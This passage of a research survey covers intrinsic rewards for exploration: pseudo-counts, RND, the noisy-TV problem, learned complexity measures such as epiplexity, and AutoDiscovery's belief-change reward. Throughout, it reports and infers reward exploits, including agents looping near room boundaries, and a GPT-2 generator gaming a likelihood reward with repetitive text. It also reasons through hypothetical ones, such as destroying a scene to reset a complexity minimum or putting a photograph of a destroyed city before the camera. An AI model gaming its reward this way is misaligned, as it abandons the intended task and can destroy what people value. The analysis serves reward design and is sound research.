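Unlike SMiRL agents, which gain reward by staying with what is familiar, agents rewarded for surprise seek out what they cannot yet predict. In the large-scale study of curiosity by Burda and colleagues, agents rewarded only for prediction error avoided dying, because death returned them to the opening of the game, which they could already predict. This partly explains why curious agents often play well without receiving the score. In Pong, however, the agents learned to keep the ball bouncing instead of winning points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the game emulator malfunctioned.

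### Counting visits with a density model

When an agent sees images, the 1/√N bonus for rarely visited states needs a substitute for the visit count N. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) derived a substitute called the pseudo-count from a density model that keeps learning from the agent's observations.

The model first assigns the new image a probability ρ. It then trains on that image once and assigns it a new probability ρ′, which is normally higher. If the model were simply counting, it would have seen the image N times in n observations, so ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations gives

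N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

The prediction gain, log ρ′ − log ρ, is how much one training step on the image raises its log-likelihood. Because whole images have tiny probabilities, N is approximately 1/(e^gain − 1).

If the gain is 0.01 nats, the pseudo-count N is 1/(1.01005 − 1), or about 99.5, and the bonus 1/√N is about 0.10. If the gain is 0.69 nats, the training step nearly doubles the image's probability, so the pseudo-count and the bonus are both about 1. Bellemare and colleagues multiplied the bonus by 0.05, and they added 0.01 to every pseudo-count so that the bonus stays finite when the count is zero.

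This bonus depends on how much the log-likelihood changes, not on its level as surprisal does. A very improbable image yields only a small bonus if training on it barely changes the model.

A test of the method used Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken waited at the bottom of the screen for 250,000 frames, tried to cross for the next 250,000, and then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at first and grew roughly in proportion to the real count, but was much smaller. It also rose slightly during the second wait, because scenes with the chicken at the bottom and at the top share some structure.

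### Results on Atari games

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game with 24 rooms in its first level, many traps and very few rewards. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. With the pseudo-count bonus, an agent learned to pass through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

The crude density model in that work, CTS, predicted each pixel of a small grey image from nearby pixels. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) replaced CTS with a small PixelCNN. A neural network trained at a steady rate keeps changing, so its prediction gains do not shrink as fast as the theory requires. The researchers therefore multiplied each gain by 0.1/√n after n updates and set negative gains to zero. After 10,000 updates, a gain of 0.69 gives a bonus of about 0.026, compared with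 1 without the scaling. The table shows average maximum scores, with earlier published scores for an agent without a bonus.

| Game | No bonus | CTS pseudo-counts | PixelCNN pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 3,706 | 2,514 |
| Private Eye | 147 | 8,359 | 15,807 |
| Venture | 163 | 82 | 1,356 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 498 | 859 |

PixelCNN did better than CTS in 52 of 57 games. These scores were not due to the bonus alone, because the agents with a bonus also used a learning rule that takes into account the actual rewards from the rest of the episode. In the hardest games, neither the bonus nor this rule helped much on its own, but together they produced rapid progress.

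The PixelCNN bonus never fully disappeared. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent kept returning to one side of a room with a torch, although nothing there raised its score. Ostrovski and colleagues consider such lasting rewards useful because they give the agent milestones to return to. But collecting a novelty reward for a familiar place is also a mild exploit. When they made the prediction gains 10 to 100 times larger, some runs set records, including 39,000 points in Private Eye, but training could become less stable and long-term performance worse.

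Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, questioned how much these bonuses help. They trained the same modern agent with each of several bonuses for 200 million frames, and tuned every bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, the old CTS pseudo-counts reached about 5,000 points and matched the newer methods. In five of six hard games, however, the bonuses did no better than occasional random actions. In a set of mostly easy games, pseudo-counts made the agent worse at every game except Seaquest.

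Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that better learning algorithms, rather than better bonuses, may explain much of the reported progress. The losses in easy games show that a novelty bonus can distract an agent from its task. The benchmark compares scores, not behaviour, so it does not show whether the agents had found something like the torch room.

### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error has a reason to watch television static forever, because it can never predict the next picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem to Schmidhuber's work in 1991, soon after he first used prediction errors as rewards.

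Burda and colleagues put the television in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where an agent had to reach a goal worth one point. Without the television, an agent with no curiosity reward never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added the television and an action that changed the channel at random, the curious agents learned drastically more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently. The paper shows this result in learning curves but gives no number for the slowdown.

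The experiment compared two ways of describing the images to the prediction model. One used a random network, and the other used features trained to reveal which action the agent had taken. Both versions slowed down. The trained features should leave out anything the agent cannot affect, so they could leave out a television that changes by itself, but not one the agent controls with a remote.

Burda and colleagues had built this trap on purpose because they had not seen the problem in ordinary games. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) soon reported it in one, Montezuma's Revenge. The agent received a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, and the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it had just chosen. The agent learned to move back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could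 not know whether one more step would take it across. It scored 400 points, while an agent with no bonus scored 2,497. Similar behaviour appeared in Pitfall! and Private Eye.

Suppose the chance of crossing is one half. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is halfway between the features of the two rooms, and its error is a quarter of the squared distance between them, whichever room appears. More training cannot reduce this error, and the agent earns the most reward at boundaries between rooms that look very different. This is stronger evidence of an exploit than the maze experiment, because nobody designed the game to contain a trap.

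### Random network distillation

The same paper proposed random network distillation (RND), which serves the same purpose without a density model. A fixed network with random weights converts each image into a list of numbers. A second network trains on the agent's observations to predict those numbers, and its error is the novelty reward. The correct numbers for a given image never change, so uncertainty about which image comes next adds no error. The error should be high only for images unlike those the second network has trained on.

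With RND, the agent scored 8,152 in Montezuma's Revenge, and the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. Once the agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or moved in between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations remained rare in its experience because they are hard to reach.

RND works well with a television that has a few fixed channels, since each channel soon becomes familiar. Static is harder because every frame is new. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested RND in a maze where the agent could choose at any time to look at fresh static. RND gave its highest rewards to the static, and the RND agent did worse at finding the goal than an agent with no bonus. Le and colleagues then added a memory that learns to reconstruct past prediction errors, and rewarded only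 the errors that the memory reconstructed badly. The average task reward rose to 0.9, slightly above the 0.85 of the agent with no bonus.

How often the agent encounters the noise also matters. In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), an RND agent still explored a whole small maze under one kind of noise, which guaranteed it a 75% chance of seeing the maze without interference. It did much worse under another kind that removed this guarantee.

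### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Schmidhuber's compression progress reward avoids the noisy-television problem in principle, because a model cannot get better at predicting static. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) defines a reward of this kind as the log-likelihood of an observation under the updated model minus its log-likelihood under the previous one. An agent earns nothing for observing pure noise if the noise does not improve the model's predictions.

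Prediction gain has the same form, but whether it rewards memorising static depends on the test data. In Schmidhuber's full version, the old and new models both compress the agent's entire history, and the compressed size can include the model itself. A model that merely stored the static would therefore gain nothing. Practical versions have tested models on only part of the history to save computation. Pseudo-counts test the model on the image it has just trained on, so memorising a little of the static counts as an improvement.

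A simple model shows how long static can keep producing a bonus. Suppose the model counts how often each of eight shades appears at each pixel of a 42 by 42 image, the size used in the Atari experiments. After m frames of static, training on one more raises that frame's log-likelihood by about 1,764 × 7/m nats. After 10,000 frames, the gain is still about 1.2 nats and the pseudo-count about 0.4, so the model still scores fresh static as almost completely new. After a million frames, the bonus has fallen to about 0.11, whereas the bonus for a fixed picture would be only 0.01 after 10,000 showings. A model that shares what it learns across pixels would adapt to static much faster.

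Random content that repeats is easier to handle, because a count bonus for it shrinks with each repeat. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a small world with four possible observations, in which the agent can keep a random display running. A surprisal reward favours the display even when the agent already knows the odds exactly, and planning further ahead does not remove this preference. If all four observations are equally likely, the agent earns 2 bits for each one forever, whereas a count bonus would fall to about 0.02 for each one after 10,000 observations.

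Progress rewards also depend on what the model can learn. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π, which a short program can compute but which look random to a simple statistical model. An agent with such a model would earn no more progress reward from them than from static.

Hou, An and Du (2025) tested a practical progress reward called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM) in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. One network predicts the next observation, and a second learns how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The reward is this expected error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. The second network averages over past errors because one unusually noisy observation could otherwise look like progress or decline.

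In a maze with 2,176 possible states, LPM agents visited 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when a random photograph replaced the view whenever they stood idle. In both conditions, they visited more states than agents using any other method tested. In the maze without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations did slightly better than LPM.

The researchers also used a simple driving task in which an extra action froze the car and showed random numbers in place of its position and speed. They measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent explored.

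| Novelty reward | Explored without noise | Explored with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on features that reveal the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM lost the least to noise, but two of these rivals explored considerably more when there was no noise. LPM's lead over the disagreement method under noise is uncertain, because there were only five runs and LPM's results varied widely. Other tests used Atari games that showed random photographs when the agent stood idle. In Space Invaders, LPM's score fell by 3.9%, while the method that did best on the ordinary version lost its entire score. Hou and colleagues prove a link between their reward and information gain, but the proof assumes noise of one simple form.

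Work from 2026 continues in this direction. *CIG* proposes a bonus based on information gain and tests it with a region of random content that changes only when the agent takes a particular action. *Curiosity-Critic* uses a grid where half the cells show random pictures, and compares RND based on the agent's position with RND based on the picture. The position contains no noise, so an agent scored on position has no reason to stay for the pictures. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* subtracts a penalty for randomness that learning cannot reduce, but cancels the penalty where the noise leads to something the agent can learn.

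### New things that look simple

All this work deals with rewarding agents too much for noise. Researchers have paid much less attention to the opposite error, rewarding agents too little for something new but simple.

Based on the image measurements, an agent rewarded for surprisal under the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 would usually get a larger reward from another ordinary photograph than from the first house number it ever saw.

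Prediction gain removes much of this error, but not necessarily all of it. Suppose the strip model from the beginning scores black and white pictures of 42 by 42 pixels, and learns from experience how often a pixel matches its neighbour. The agent has seen 10,000 views of a room in which 95% of pixels match. The table compares four cases for the agent's next observation.

| Next observation | Matching pixels | Surprisal (nats) | Prediction gain (nats) | Pseudo-count | Bonus |
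|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another view of the room | 95% | 350 | 0.0001 on average | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| First blank wall | 100% | 90 | 0.009 | 107 | 0.10 |
| First cluttered shelf | 80% | 1,129 | 0.084 | 11 | 0.30 |
| First frame of static | 50% | 2,687 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.06 |

Surprisal ranks the blank wall below the familiar room. The pseudo-count bonus ranks it above the room, but is calculated as if the wall had appeared 107 times, when the agent has never seen it. The wall's bonus is a third of the shelf's because the model already assigns a high probability to pixels matching, and a blank wall raises that probability only slightly. A real density model has far more parameters and might identify the wall as new, so the example does not show how large the error is in practice.

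The main rewards should respond to noise, repetition and simplicity as follows. The last column is mostly inference.

| Reward | Fresh static | A few fixed pictures in random order | A new but simple scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Stays high | Stays at the entropy of the sequence | Can be lower than for familiar clutter |
| Prediction error | Stays high | Stays high, because the next picture is unpredictable | High if the scene appears suddenly, then low |
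| RND | High until the predictor copes with static in general | Fades as each picture becomes familiar | Depends on how the random network represents it |
| Prediction gain | Fades, perhaps very slowly | Fades as the pictures repeat | Above zero, but possibly too low |
| Compression progress | Close to zero once the model treats it as random | Fades once the model has learned the pictures | Low, because there is little to learn |

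A low reward for a blank wall is reasonable if the aim is to learn as much as possible. But rewarding simple observations less is a problem when they matter, such as a plain door or a key on an empty floor.

The closest evidence from trained agents comes from Le and colleagues. In one of their tasks, the agent had to find a key and open a door, and its view was almost empty most of the time. One bonus was the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation and then reconstructs it. Agents with this bonus scored 1.4 out of 100, compared with 48.3 for RND and 0 for no bonus. The researchers speculate that the nearly empty views all produced similar errors, even when the agent picked up the key. Adding their memory of past errors raised the score to 91.2, so the errors apparently contained information about the key beyond their size. This evidence is indirect because an autoencoder's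 error is not a likelihood.

The Freeway experiment gives weak support from a real density model, since the pseudo-count for reaching the top rose while the chicken was only waiting. In Pong, Ostrovski and colleagues found that PixelCNN's surprisal jumped whenever a distinctive green frame appeared at the start of an episode. This could be a counterexample if the frame was plain, but they do not describe it in enough detail to tell.

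None of these studies directly tested whether agents neglect new objects because the objects look simple. Researchers could test this by placing a plain new object and a visually complex one in the same familiar room, equally easy to reach, then recording the reward the agent receives when it first sees each object and how often it returns to each.

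## Learned measures of complexity as a reward

An agent rewarded for surprise has no reason to leave its surroundings intact, because a collapsing building is at least as surprising as a standing one. Buckley and colleagues proposed their complexity reward partly to give agents such a reason. They start from a thought experiment by Elon Musk, in which an AI built only to produce strawberries levels cities to make room for fields. The fields would presumably look simpler than the cities.

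The researchers also wanted faster learning in tasks where the only reward comes at the end. They expected rising complexity to be a sign of success, because living things and players of strategy games both have to gather resources and turn them into structures.

### The reward and its test

The score comes from the encoder of a variational autoencoder. Each of the encoder's layers contains many filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the picture. The last layer leads to the hidden code, a bottleneck of 256 numbers. Buckley and colleagues divide the picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and add up the entropy of every feature map:

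C = Σ H(feature map), over all tiles, layers and filters.

The reward is (C − C_min) / (C_max − C_min), where C_min is the lowest value encountered so far and C_max is the highest value possible in theory.

The test environment was a simplified version of Tiberian Sun, a strategy game about building bases. In each round the agent saw an enemy unit and chose a unit to fight it, and a formula using the units' cost, health, armour and weapons decided the winner. After a win, the program drew new buildings and units on the next square of empty terrain. After a loss, it erased the most recent square.

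The researchers compared four rewards, with 250 training sessions for each. One came only at the end of the episode. Another, called "perfect", added +1 for every battle won and −1 for every battle lost. The other two added a score for the picture after each battle, either visual complexity or "visual entropy", which counts the different pixel values in the picture. Agents rewarded for visual complexity learned about as fast as those with the perfect reward. Their lead over agents with only the end-of-episode reward grew as episodes lengthened from 10 battles to 40. At 40 battles, agents rewarded for visual entropy learned noticeably more slowly than those rewarded for visual complexity.

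In a second test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the program drew a base that grew for as long as the pole stayed up. The visual complexity reward again worked about as well as the perfect reward, but this time the visual entropy reward worked better than both. The researchers suggest that its noise helped the agent explore.

In both tests, the agent could change the picture only by succeeding or failing at the task. It never chose what to build, where to build it or what to knock down, so it couldn't score well without succeeding. Almost any score that rises as the base grows should work here, which may be why counting pixel values did so well. The safety claim also went untested, because the terrain started empty and the agent could lose only its own base. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the reward suits only environments where success makes the picture more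 complex, and they hope to add a measure of complex behaviour over time.

The formula could reward temporary destruction. Suppose C_max is 100, C_min is 50 and the current scene has a C of 60, which gives a reward of 0.2. If the agent flattens the scene once and C falls to 20, C_min also falls to 20. After it rebuilds the scene, the same C of 60 gives a reward of 0.5. This exploit is an inference from the formula. It probably could not arise in the strategy game, where empty terrain would already have set a low minimum.

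### Noise and effective complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a picture is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and white noise has nearly the highest possible value. There are far fewer short programs than pictures, so fewer than one random picture in a million can be produced by a program even 20 bits shorter than the picture itself. Photographs compress much further, so a reward for Kolmogorov complexity would favour white noise over photographs.

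Effective complexity, a concept from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, counts only the information needed to describe a picture's regularities. Sophistication, a related but more precise concept, is the length of the shortest description of a set in which the picture is a typical member. Static is typical of the set of all possible pictures, which takes very few bits to describe. A blank picture is also typical of a set with a short description. A street scene scores higher because the description of its set has to cover features such as buildings, windows and perspective.

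Neither effective complexity nor sophistication gives a practical score. Buckley and colleagues note that effective complexity does not specify what counts as a regularity. For sophistication, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which implies that no proof can show that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a fixed limit, often no more than a few thousand bits.

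Buckley and colleagues therefore use the autoencoder as a substitute. They argue that noise cannot pass through the bottleneck, so accounting for reconstruction accuracy excludes it. But their published formula measures the entropy of the encoder's feature maps and has no term for reconstruction accuracy. A filter gives almost the same number everywhere on a blank wall, so its map has almost no entropy. Static makes the early filters' outputs vary across the whole image, so their maps should have high entropy, though later layers might respond less.

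The paper also treats the same sum as an estimate of both Kolmogorov complexity and effective complexity, although noise has high Kolmogorov complexity and low effective complexity. It reports no score for noise, so it is only an inference that static would score highly, but the argument against that inference does not apply to the published formula. Adding a reconstruction term would probably exclude static, but it would also penalise real structures that the autoencoder had not learned to reconstruct.

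### Grouping pixels by colour

*Minimum description length clustering to measure meaningful image complexity* (Mahon and Lukasiewicz, 2024) presents a measure that gives white noise a score of zero. It sorts pixels into at most eight groups by colour and labels each pixel with its group. It then slides a 4 by 4 window across the picture and counts the pixels of each group inside it. The entropy of these counts over all window positions is the first part of the score. The method then sorts the counts into groups and repeats the process with windows of size 8, 16 and 32, which respond to larger structures. The total score is the sum of the four entropies.

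To handle noise, the measure uses the number of groups that minimises the bits needed to describe the groups plus the bits needed to describe the pixels given the groups. For a red car on a grey road, separate groups for red and grey reduce the total. For static with colours spread evenly over the whole range, extra groups increase the total, so the method uses only one. Every pixel then has the same label, every window has the same counts, and the entropy is zero.

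The table compares the full measure with a version that always uses five groups and with a score based on how much JPEG can compress the picture. Each method's highest score is 1.

| Pictures | Full measure | Always five groups | JPEG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR photographs | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Fine repeating textures | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
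| Stripes | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| White noise | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.57 |

An agent could not raise this score by adding noise to an ordinary view. When Mahon and Lukasiewicz added random noise to photographs, the scores hardly changed until the noise level reached 10%, then fell steadily.

However, a fractal can score very well. Mahon and Lukasiewicz tested nine computer-generated fractals, which are pictures of coloured patches made by a short procedure that repeatedly shifts the midpoints of lines. Before rescaling, the roughest fractal scored 47.75, while 300 ImageNet photographs averaged 41.77. They do not compare these two scores, and they tested only one fractal at each level of roughness. Still, the results show that a picture from a short program can outscore the average photograph. An agent might learn to display such a picture, but that is an inference.

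Some kinds of noise may also score above zero, because the proof covers only noise whose colours are spread evenly over the whole range. Suppose each pixel on a screen randomly takes one of four distinct colours. The method should then find four real groups, and the group counts in a 4 by 4 window would have an entropy of about 8.1 bits. The paper's worked example, an ImageNet photograph, scored 8.0 on this first part and another 35 on the later parts. The four-colour static would probably score little on the later parts, because its window counts would not form clear groups.

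The measure is also slow, taking 2 to 8 seconds per picture on average. Even at 2 seconds, scoring ten million observations one after another would take about 231 days.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues define structure by what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Let P be a program that assigns probabilities to data X and runs within a time limit T, and let |P| be its length in bits. The best program P* is the one that minimises

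|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, which measures structure. The other term, the average surprisal under P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures randomness.

Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because the best model of them is a tiny program that gives every sequence the same probability. Endless repetition also has almost none. The time limit matters for pseudorandom numbers, which a short program computes from a secret starting number. Their Kolmogorov complexity is low, but under standard assumptions in cryptography no fast program can tell them from real noise. Finzi and colleagues prove that such numbers have nearly the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. An agent therefore could not make encrypted data count as structure.

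Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The quicker estimate plots the network's loss (its surprisal on each new item) during training and takes the area between that curve and the final loss. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 items. If the items are static, the loss stays at 8 bits per item and the area is zero. If every item is the same and the loss falls evenly from 8 to 0 over the first 10, the area is about 40 bits. If the data have rich structure and the loss falls evenly from 8 to 4 over the whole run, the area is 2,000 bits.

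A more rigorous method trains a second network on data that the first one generates, and adds up the KL divergences between the two networks during training. It usually takes 2 to 10 times as long as the quick estimate. The quick estimate tends to be several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets in the same order in these experiments.

In one of the main experiments, networks predicted cellular automata. These are rows of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

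| Rule | Behaviour | Training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Rapid success | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | No progress | High | Almost none |
| 54 | A mix of order and disorder | Slow, continued progress | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short and require the same amount of compute. Rule 54 can produce data with high epiplexity from a few lines of code. An agent with a screen might therefore earn a high score by running this rule repeatedly, starting from a new random row each time. This is an inference, since no agent took part.

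This exploit depends on the scoring model's computing power. Another test on rule 54 included networks that could work through the intermediate steps. Above a certain amount of computing, such a network suddenly became the best model and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network had learned the short rule itself. A scoring model with less computing power would still rate the same pattern as highly structured.

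Changing how data are presented can also raise epiplexity. The researchers trained networks on records of chess games in which the final board came either before or after the list of moves. The same games had more epiplexity when the board came first, because the network had to work out how the position had arisen. The extra structure was useful, since networks trained with the board first were also better at judging which side was ahead. In a third experiment, networks predicted four steps of rule 30 with some of the starting cells hidden. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, as long as the network had enough computing power to work out what was missing. By inference, an agent might raise its score by looking at results before causes, or by covering part of a scene.

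Among natural datasets, web text had the most epiplexity, chess games had less and small photographs had the least. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was random detail in the pixels. An agent rewarded for epiplexity might therefore prefer a screen of varied text to a view of a garden. Finzi and colleagues proposed the measure for choosing training data, not for rewarding agents. They stress that it counts structure whether or not the structure is useful for a given task.

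### A text generator rewarded for epiplexity

Epiplexity describes a whole dataset, so it is awkward to use as a reward for single observations. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither estimation method naturally gives a low-compute signal for each batch of data. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues used an approximation to get around this in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026).

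In one experiment, a language model, the generator, was trained to write text for another, the learner. Each new batch of text went into a store of everything the generator had written. The generator's reward was how much training on the batch reduced the learner's loss on a sample from this store. This reward is a form of compression progress. Both models started as GPT-2, a small language model.

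The researchers also trained generators on two simpler rewards, one for text with a high likelihood and one for the learner's progress on the current batch alone. The second is much like the prediction gain behind pseudo-counts. The table describes the generated text at the end of training. Perplexity, measured here by the original GPT-2, rises with the average surprisal per token, so very low values mean highly predictable text.

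| Text | Perplexity | Share of four-token sequences that repeat earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 25.4 | 3.4% |
| GPT-2 without further training | 63.1 | 1.6% |
| Generator rewarded for epiplexity | 58.2 | 0.7% |
| Generator rewarded for high likelihood | 5.8 | 46.8% |
| Generator rewarded for progress on the current batch | 169.7 | 0.2% |

The generators trained on the two simpler rewards learned to exploit them. The one rewarded for likelihood became highly repetitive, much like the agent that produces only heads in the coin example. The one rewarded for progress on the current batch drifted towards noise. The generator rewarded for epiplexity did neither in 6,000 updates. Similar training moved the other two generators far from where they started, so this result wasn't simply due to training too weak to find an exploit.

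This is the best evidence so far that a complexity reward can withstand some optimisation, but it comes from small models that could already write fluent text. Su and colleagues optimised an approximation of epiplexity, and they leave open whether maximising it also maximises epiplexity itself. The generator's samples kept the style of news articles and blog posts, but much of their content was invented or incoherent. The reward depends only on what the learner can learn from the text, so a false statement gets the same reward as an equally learnable true one.

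### Counting the ways a picture can vary

Diffusion models can score the complexity of a single picture. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) does this with local intrinsic dimension, which it explains as the number of variables needed to describe a picture. Kamkari and colleagues found that this quantity was lower for simple images. When a diffusion model removes noise, it strongly corrects changes that make a picture unrealistic and leaves other changes mostly alone, so its corrections indicate how many ways a realistic picture can vary. The paper reports that its estimates closely match people's impressions of complexity and that the method works on models as large as Stable Diffusion.

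*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) estimates an intrinsic dimension of 66 for a handwritten 1 and 152 for a handwritten 9. According to *Energy Matching* (2025), such estimates become unreliable for clean pictures because diffusion models do not learn the corrections at zero noise. The paper proposes a different type of generative model that avoids this problem.

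None of these papers uses the estimate as a reward, but breaking things would probably raise it. A vase has six variables, three for position and three for orientation. If it shatters into 100 pieces, each piece has six of its own, for up to 600 in total. Some pieces will be hidden or rest against others, so the true number is lower, but the broken vase can still vary in many more ways than the whole one. Gravel, fallen leaves and clutter should have high estimates for the same reason. Static would have the maximum dimension, 3,072 for a small colour picture, if the model had learned to model static. If the model had never seen static, it is unclear what the estimate would be.

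### Destroying the original and still scoring well

The closest evidence from agents that could act destructively comes from a reward for movement and novelty, not complexity. In *Carle's Game* (Davis, 2021), agents could switch cells on and off within one square region of a two-dimensional cellular automaton. The reward combined a novelty bonus from random network distillation with the speed of the live cells' centre of mass, to encourage agents to build gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. One type of agent evolved to clear every live cell, which moved the centre of mass abruptly to the middle of the grid, and then send out a wave of new cells. This could earn about ten times as much reward as a glider. Agents also earned a small, steady reward by keeping cells flickering chaotically at the edge of their region. Agents that could only set the starting pattern did find gliders.

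*Update 2021-07-27* (2021), a post from the same project, Carle's Game, tested a prediction-error reward on fixed patterns. The reward was higher for grids with many live cells, even when they were predictable. It stayed high for one dense, coral-like pattern long after the pattern had stopped changing, so dense texture can earn a novelty reward without anything new happening.

For the complexity measures, the cheapest high-scoring scenes would probably be these:

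| Measure | Cheap scene | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code length | White noise | Shown on fixed pictures |
| Number of different pixel values | A smooth rainbow of colours | Inferred |
| Entropy of feature maps | Static or dense texture | Inferred |
| Clustering measure | A rough fractal | Shown on fixed pictures |
| Epiplexity | Rule 54 from changing starting rows | Shown for the data, inferred for an agent |
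| Local intrinsic dimension | Rubble or gravel | Inferred |

An agent may not even need a special pattern. The measures that score pictures do not distinguish a city from a good photograph of it, so an agent could photograph the city, destroy it and put the photograph in front of its camera, and its score would hardly change. A screen showing many different photographs might score higher than the city did. This is an inference too, but it follows from the fact that these measures take pictures as input.

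If the original scene scores highly, an agent that destroys it does lose reward at first. Suppose a scene earns 0.6 per step, and the agent spends 50 steps at 0.1 while it clears the scene and builds another that earns 0.7. It loses 25 during those steps, then gains an extra 0.1 per step, so it recovers the loss after another 250 steps. A patient agent would therefore replace the scene, though one that values distant rewards much less than immediate ones might leave it alone.

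Rewarding increases in epiplexity, as Su and colleagues did, would protect the original even less. Once the learner has extracted all it can from a room, the agent would earn more reward only by replacing the contents with something new that the learner can still learn from.

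## Language models as judges of novelty

The scores described so far rate pictures, video frames and text, but a language model can also rate a scientific claim. Researchers can ask the model whether the claim is true, run an experiment, show it the result and ask again. If its answers change, the result was new to the model. One group has used this change to steer automated research, and others have used a language model's probabilities to reward its reasoning.

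### How AutoDiscovery rewards surprise

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches a dataset for surprising patterns without a person supplying a research question. Agents based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, propose a hypothesis and an experiment, write Python code to run the experiment, and review the result. Every experiment analyzes existing data.

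To measure belief, the system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, then asks 30 more times with the result in view. If k answers are "true" before the experiment and m after it, the system represents the two beliefs as Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a probability:

before: Beta(1 + k, 31 − k)

after: Beta(1 + k + m, 61 − k − m)

The average belief is (1 + k)/32 before and (1 + k + m)/62 after. The reward is 1 if the average reaches or crosses 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues call this change a "surprisal", although it is a yes-or-no event, not a negative log-likelihood.

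Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times before the experiment and 3 times after. The average belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45, which earns the reward. With 9 "true" answers afterwards, it would fall only to 0.55, which earns nothing. Near the threshold, a small change is enough. If the model answers "true" 16 times before and 13 times after, the average moves from 0.53 to 0.48 and earns the same reward as the drop from 0.78 to 0.45.

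The rewards steer a tree search. Each node in the tree is a tested hypothesis, and the language model proposes new ones after reading the hypotheses and results on the same branch. The search favours nodes with a high value of

average reward in the node's subtree + C √(2 ln N(parent) / N(node)),

where N counts the tests made at or below a node and C is a constant. The first term sends the search back to branches that have paid well, and the second sends it to branches it has neglected.

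The researchers gave the system 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods using the same reward, and did best on 17 of the datasets. When they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, a greedy search did as well as the system. These comparisons show how well each search optimises the reward, but they don't test whether the reward measures novelty.

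### Whether people were surprised too

To test the reward, Agarwal and colleagues ran the search with four different rewards and had people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject rate the resulting hypotheses. Three of the rewards came from asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. The table gives the average human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

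| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked if surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked if interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked if useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Hypotheses from the belief-change reward scored far higher on surprise than the others, but they were no more interesting or useful. Part of the gap in surprise may come from how the study measured it. The survey asked people how strongly they believed each hypothesis, not whether it surprised them, so "surprising" probably means that their belief disagreed with the result. The belief-change reward measures almost the same thing, while the other three rewards do not.

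The participants typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis and did not see what the system had already found, so the survey could not show whether the search was returning the same discovery many times.

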